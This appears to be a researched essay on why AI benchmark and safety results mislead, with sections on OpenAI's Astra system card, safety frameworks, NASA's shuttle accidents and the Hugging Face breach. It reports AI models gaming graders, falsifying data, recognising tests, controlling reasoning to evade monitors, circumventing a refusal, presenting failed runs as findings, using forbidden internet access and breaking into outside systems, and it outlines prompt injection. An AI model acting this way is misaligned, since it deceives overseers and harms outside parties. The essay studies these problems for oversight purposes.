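When developers move to a harder benchmark, scores start low again. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best system scored 2.5% at the benchmark's release, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Someone who saw only the 2.5% could easily think that AI had barely begun to be useful, although models of the same period solved most of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. Researchers can prevent this mistake by running old models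 on the new benchmark, which shows the total change on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index similarly combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

### Replacing a test and moving the goalposts

There are good reasons to replace a benchmark. Models may have seen the answers, the grading may be wrong, or the test may not measure the ability people care about. These problems are common. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, in its latest reviews, graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

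Someone moves the goalposts if they would have taken a low score as evidence that AI is weak, but dismiss a high score on the same test as meaningless. People who worry about AI can make the reverse mistake if they find every high score alarming but would have dismissed a low one. OpenAI's complaint that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions is different, because a test with that flaw is faulty whatever the scores are.

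It helps to say in advance what a result would mean. Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that AI could do research autonomously or had reached AGI. Anyone who points out those limits now is applying the original standard. But someone who said in 2025 that the 8% score proved AI was no match for experts would need to explain why a high score now means less than the low score did then.

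### When benchmarks overstate ability

People who rely on benchmarks alone might also overestimate AI's capabilities. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. They concluded that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

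Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

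*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round that November, in which, again, none of the six models met the standard of an ordinary employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index. So two models with almost the same benchmark results can differ a lot in how well they do real work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

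These results also show how a pass-fail measure can hide progress. AI's work was not good enough to pass in either October or November, but if Epoch graded both rounds alike, Fable's score rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had begun using it for that. Removing the task was reasonable, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can already do, it could report for years that AI fails everything on the list while handing over more of its work to AI.

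### Whether gradual change protects people

Although gradual progress can hide the total change, it may also keep people safe. If AI improves slowly enough, people can find its faults while the damage is small, and write laws and change their working habits before the next improvement arrives. There is some evidence that progress is gradual. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 3,000 text-based tasks from people whose jobs include those tasks. They found that AI is improving across many tasks at once, which they compare to a rising tide, and saw little sign of sudden surges on a few.

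Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a sudden advance in AI methods would affect society slowly. Companies first have to turn the advance into products, and then people and organisations have to learn to use them. Factories needed decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

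Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for similar reasons, and the companies with poor safety records mostly did worse in the market.

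Nineteen months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, kept the core of this argument. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. These findings do not show that the danger has passed. Kapoor and colleagues want to keep measuring whether AI can automate AI research. They also say that institutions need serious reform and that society's ability to withstand shocks is the most neglected defence.

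### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, answered the 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked mainly at the most careful ones. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, individual doctors turned to ChatGPT themselves, and one study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are consistent with AI's small share of working hours, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. But the AI Futures Project points out that a short session can matter if an official uses it to set tariffs.

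In its reply, the AI Futures Project also accepts that progress will be continuous, but denies that this makes it slow. It compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. To show the danger of waiting for certainty, it recalls early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global pandemic, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast. The growthers were right, though the AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

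Much of this disagreement is about where the danger would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from putting AI to use, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. If they are right, slow adoption by hospitals, courts and factories gives everyone more time. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. In that case, slow adoption elsewhere would be poor evidence of safety, and the public could keep comparing one released model with the next while the biggest changes happened inside the companies.

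Even where Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, gradual change protects people only if somebody responds to it. Their example of new rules for automated trading doesn't show that institutions respond to slow change, because those rules followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden and conspicuous collapse in share prices. The people in Moore and colleagues' data had years to adapt to unusual temperatures but showed no sign of doing so. Aviation is more encouraging. Regulators have held AI to existing safety standards, so they compare a new system with a fixed requirement rather than with last year's system. Where such standards exist, slow progress gives people time to apply them. But most of the standards for frontier models were written by the companies that build them.

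## How AI companies can come to trust their own safety results

A company has some reason to worry less when its new frontier model does better on safety tests than the previous one. But a safety score can improve while the danger stays the same, like the falling chart in Karnofsky's story. By 2026 researchers had measured several ways this can happen, some of them in models in public use.

### Learning what the grader wants

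Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a company catches its model lying about finished work and trains it to stop. The model's score would improve equally whether it learned to be honest or learned only that graders penalise this kind of lie.

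Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

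An early version of the model broke its promise in 40% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. Someone who looked only at the copies that had learned the grader rewarded honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, and might have concluded that training was making the model more honest.

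The 9% is partly good news, because it means a grader that rewards the right thing mostly gets the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues worry more about cases where the grader is wrong, is absent, or no longer has any power over the model. They tested only coding tasks, and companies add safety training before they release a model, so these figures are not estimates for any model on sale.

The researchers used invented documents because a model may suspect it is being tested if its instructions describe a grader's preferences. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote its code the way users wanted rather than the way the grader preferred.

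### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Companies now report these measurements in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of the model in six artificial situations where it could deceive people. At a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

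In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

Apollo was right to be cautious, but test awareness at these rates can't easily explain such a large drop. If Astra had recognised the test in half its runs, always behaved well in those, and otherwise been as dishonest as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have falsified data in about 18% of runs, roughly a hundred times the observed 0.17%. For awareness to explain the drop, Astra would have had to either recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs, usually without mentioning it, or recognise it mainly in the runs where it would otherwise have cheated.

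Models sometimes notice a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.8, which used a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The detector found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This is far below 99.5%, though it comes from a different model in a different setting.

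The chain of thought may also become a worse guide to what a model has noticed. OpenAI instructed its models to control their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. A model with this much control could avoid mentioning in its written reasoning that it suspects a test. So if a later system card reports less evaluation awareness, readers will need other evidence to know whether the model notices tests less often or just mentions them less often.

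### When a test becomes too easy

A test that every recent model passes can't show which of them is safer. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection because recent models had nearly perfect scores. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model that reads it. On a harder test, the rate at which OpenAI's models resisted them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so that test also has little room left to show improvement.

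Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks taken from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI's own test implies, the figure for Astra would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist than OpenAI's.

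Both tests show Astra is an improvement. But someone who saw only the 99.79% might think prompt injection was no longer a problem and let the model read strangers' emails while it had access to a bank account.

### When a test leaves out the conditions of use

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test for similar behaviour. It took the hardest problems from the same benchmark and added a second target to the surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this second target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it penalises cheating and unauthorised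 actions in training generally.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied similar behaviour in a different situation. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to the system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. AISI wrote in a September post that Astra took such actions more often than previous OpenAI models. This suggests that Astra is worse than its predecessors at staying within its permissions, although OpenAI's test suggests that it is better.

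The two results are compatible if Astra has learned to respect some kinds of boundaries better than others. People who use AI at work won't always spell out what it must not do, so the 12% may matter more to them than the zero.

AISI's test could also overstate the danger. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows the environment is simulated, the 12% result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anyone who discounts good results because of evaluation awareness should discount bad ones too. But AISI had a reason not to discount this result entirely, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding that parts of the environment were simulated.

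### Evidence that safety has improved

OpenAI wrote two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. This makes the results better evidence of Astra's alignment than a high score on a familiar test. In one test, a second AI model had just refused, on safety grounds, to approve an action. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the model being tested ran into a warning or an access restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

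OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, once with GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Astra. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the flags are independent, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. But when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed it, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer flags to 57% fewer. If Astra had behaved better only because it recognised the tests, its advantage should have shrunk.

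These results support Leike, Barak and others who think that alignment is proving tractable. OpenAI can also point to changes that might have caused the improvement, including a different mix of training data and more careful grading.

But this count, like Karnofsky's chart, includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. The monitor read the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's are less likely to reveal misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI could check whether this explains the drop by planting known misbehaviour in both models' records and comparing how much of it the monitor catches. It could also recount the flags with a monitor that sees only the models' actions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions alone revealed more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a fall in that count would be stronger evidence that misbehaviour had fallen.

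A real improvement, unlike an apparent one, should hold up in tests written by outsiders after training, in situations the company didn't think of, and when the model believes its grader wants something else. Astra did well on OpenAI's new tests but not on AISI's. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

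### OpenAI's danger thresholds

Companies use these tests to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, a level of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. They also set the thresholds and can change them. A change can be a reasonable correction, since the first thresholds were partly guesswork. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its own levels speculative. To judge a change, it helps to know whether the company made it before or after its models came close to the threshold, and whether the new rule requires more evidence of safety or less.

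The 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, changed much of this:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | Models with High or Critical capabilities allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
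| Further development | Only if the risk is "high" or lower once safeguards are in place | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Critical hacking ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as an internal advisory group decides or when leaders ask | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible |
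| Persuasion | One of the four risk areas | Handled by other company policies |

In both versions, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The change in the release rule attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, and that experts were split over the new policy. The old rule still allowed OpenAI to release a model with a high-risk ability if safeguards, such as limiting access to trusted customers, reduced the remaining risk to medium.

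Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI's staff had to repeat their tests on the model with its safeguards in place and show that it scored no worse than medium risk. Since 2025, an internal advisory group has instead reviewed a written report on the safeguards and advised whether they are good enough. OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision. The new process requires more documentation but no particular test result. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version's structure but complained that it did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

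OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite. Until then its models had been safe mainly because they were too weak to do severe harm, and it expected that to end soon. It was also releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as having "stronger requirements" for minimising severe risks. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it said they played no practical part in its work. It moved persuasion elsewhere because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

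OpenAI changed the release rule shortly before it would have started to matter. Two months later, in June 2025, the company announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. It reworded the Critical threshold for hacking much further in advance, 16 months before any of its models got near it. The new wording is also more cautious. It takes effect sooner, because a model can threaten many important systems long before it can break into all software.

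The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the damage, but a competitor's carelessness can still lower OpenAI's requirements when the danger has not fallen.

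### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

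The second version, in October 2024, extended the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, since a hurried test can easily miss a capability, but the longer interval also gave a fast-improving model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that level's safeguards. The change does badly on both questions, because Anthropic made it when a model was about to need the standard, and afterwards had less to prove. Putting other threats first may still have been reasonable, since few companies could stop a skilled and determined employee from stealing a model,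 but the case would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

The third version, in February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic separated the precautions it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe.

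A company can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still think that pausing alone would do no good. But a company that has stopped expecting anyone to pause may end up with the same policy as one that no longer sees the danger. Anthropic now gives outsiders more information about the risks it sees, but makes fewer promises about what it will do if those risks grow.

### The first "Critical" model

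On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already slowed some of its work after the Hugging Face breach, which involved a different model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

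By the start of September OpenAI was sure of the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of hacking skill. Because Astra might have seen some of the security flaws in the benchmark during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

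*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, reports that Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. In another set of Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold had still required a model to break into all software, OpenAI could more easily have argued that Astra had not reached it.

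OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop the model when it seems to exceed its permissions. It had also trained Astra to resist attempts to get forbidden help with hacking. In the company's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

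The highest rating in OpenAI's framework led to a delay and stronger safeguards, and Astra still came out that summer. This is consistent with the 2025 rules if the safeguards are as good as OpenAI judged. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needs while one was waiting for release. Its August requirements came late, though it counts in their favour that they were stricter than the old ones.

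The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the 2023 framework had put in charge of testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended heavily on its alignment tests. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect than that of earlier models, and that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI writes that it is nevertheless confident in releasing Astra because the model broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. If that finding holds only in situations like those tests, the release was riskier than OpenAI thought. OpenAI publicly acknowledged a danger by rating Astra Critical, so if it concluded too early that Astra was safe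 to release, the mistake was in judging its safeguards sufficient.

Astra's scores on hacking benchmarks don't show how often its safeguards fail. OpenAI reports those scores for a version with the wider access it offers for defensive security work, not for the version ordinary customers get, so they show roughly what Astra can do if its safeguards fail. The best published figure on how often that happens is still OpenAI's own. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, missing about one in twelve, before any further filters or monitoring.

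## How incidents come to be treated as routine

Even safeguards that rarely fail allow some incidents, and people have to decide what each one means. They may treat it as a warning of something worse, or they may explain it, fix what they can and carry on. If nothing terrible follows, they will find the next incident easier to accept. In this way, an organization can come to act as if the danger is over without anyone deciding that it is.

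### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets, and on that cold morning one joint leaked burning gas. NASA had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings, but it had kept flying the shuttle.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes this to the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because nothing bad has followed. In the space shuttle program, it began on the second flight, in 1981, when gas eroded an O-ring. The design did not allow for this erosion. Engineers looked for an explanation and a repair. They used a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became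 a Case Study*, and their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

The engineers then formally judged the remaining damage an acceptable risk, and the managers who reviewed each launch agreed. After another safe landing, they treated that amount of damage as normal. When engineers next found a damaged O-ring, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Each step was small, but by 1986 NASA was accepting damage that its engineers would probably have rejected before the first flight.

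The warnings were also hard to recognise at the time. Some were mixed, as Vaughan puts it, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, and engineers believed they had solved the problem. Others were weak, such as the badly damaged seals on a shuttle launched after unusually cold weather in January 1985, because engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted.

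NASA stopped flights to repair faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But its funding depended partly on meeting the launch schedule, and it did not stop for ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers knew about the O-ring damage but relied on the project engineers' own assessments, so each review repeated the earlier conclusion that the shuttle was safe to fly.

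Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold. Columbia Magazine reports that they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. Like A in Karnofsky's story, the managers wanted proof of danger when they could have asked for proof of safety.

### An "operational" shuttle

In 1982, after the shuttle's fourth test flight, NASA declared it "operational". This all-clear was premature because four flights without a loss could not rule out even a one-in-two chance of losing the next, and the shuttle still had unexpected faults on every mission. NASA acted on the declaration by planning more frequent launches, and it cut its safety staff as the number of flights rose. By Challenger's final flight, 24 shuttle flights without a loss had strengthened the belief that such flights were routine.

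The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

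Feynman also described how officials treated O-ring damage as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, an O-ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers meant the beam not to crack at all.

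NASA also changed its definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Engineers kept finding cracks in the blades of the shuttle's main engines, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, so by its definition no engine had failed.

Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette, because surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. According to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" because the engineers' analysis and the safe flights had convinced them that the risk was acceptable. Replacing NASA's managers might have solved the problem if they had knowingly gambled with lives, but if they sincerely believed that flying was safe, their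 successors could come to believe it too.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, began tracking anomalies systematically, and promised always to treat the shuttle as experimental. It also created a new safety office, but without the direct authority the commission called for. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers again. Vaughan writes that the growing number of safe flights helped justify this reduction by reviving the belief that the shuttle was operational.

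Meanwhile, NASA was getting used to another fault. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hitting the spacecraft. The design required the tank to shed no debris, but engineers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles after Columbia's first flight, in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. On 16 January 2003 a piece from that part struck Columbia's wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven people. A few days later, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam of about that size, said "We were comfortable with it" and rejected foam as a likely cause.

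Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and researchers tend to study the organizations that had disasters rather than the many that tolerated small faults and never hurt anyone. Vaughan acknowledges part of this problem, noting that hindsight doesn't reveal any mistakes that the reforms after Challenger prevented. But some of the evidence against NASA predates its accidents. The agency's own designs required that the O-rings not erode and the tank not shed debris, and it relaxed both requirements before it understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Relaxing a rule because it has proved too strict is different, and records made at the time should show which happened.

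### When a near miss looks like a success

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses. Students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a project manager who was short of time and skipped some checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the failure, though the manager had made the same decisions each time.

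In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover onward when there was a 95% chance of a severe storm. Driving through one carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Of the participants who knew only these odds, 13% chose to drive, compared with about 75% of those who had also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since a rover that has survived several storms could be sturdier than the 40% figure implies, but that reasoning doesn't justify the criticism of the unlucky manager.

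Near misses can make people either more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. How people see a near miss depends partly on how it is described, for instance on whether the description draws attention to damage nearby.

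Airlines behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger.

### When rare threats start to look bigger

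People can also become more alarmed as a danger shrinks. For *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (*Science*, 2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. The shift in how people judged the dots occurred even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to resist it.

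This gives sceptics a fair argument about AI. If serious misbehaviour becomes rarer, researchers who look for it may start to report milder behaviour as serious, so the danger would never seem to shrink. Some lists of AI warning signs do put contrived laboratory tests next to real break-ins.

The same habit may help explain what happened at NASA. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about which dots counted as blue. If people judge each case against the ones they have seen lately, then the more frequent incidents are, the harder people should be to alarm. Judging coloured dots is very different from rocket engineering, so this connection is only plausible. Whether incidents are frequent or rare, it would help to count them by a definition written down beforehand.

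### Trusting AI because it worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes it at length. Rehberger worries that companies let language models take actions with real consequences even though the models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker uses prompt injection. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security and gradually relax. Some stop having people check the model's work because "it worked last time".

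NASA's engineers had damaged seals to examine, but a company that has never suffered a serious attack may have no comparable evidence. Its clean record may show only that no competent attacker has tried. Attacks also differ from mechanical failures in that attackers look for the weakest point and tell each other when they find it, so a clean record can suddenly stop being a good guide to the risk.

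Rehberger's criticism applies to companies that trust models more because nothing has gone wrong yet. But models have become much harder to hijack, as Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's models found, and a company has a reason to give a model more freedom if the model did well in such tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of an AI company responding to early warnings comes from OpenAI, in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Many were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with each other. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

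| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board | On-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | The security team opens an incident, closes a known security hole and rebuilds the affected service; testing resumes |
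| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, finds that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly |

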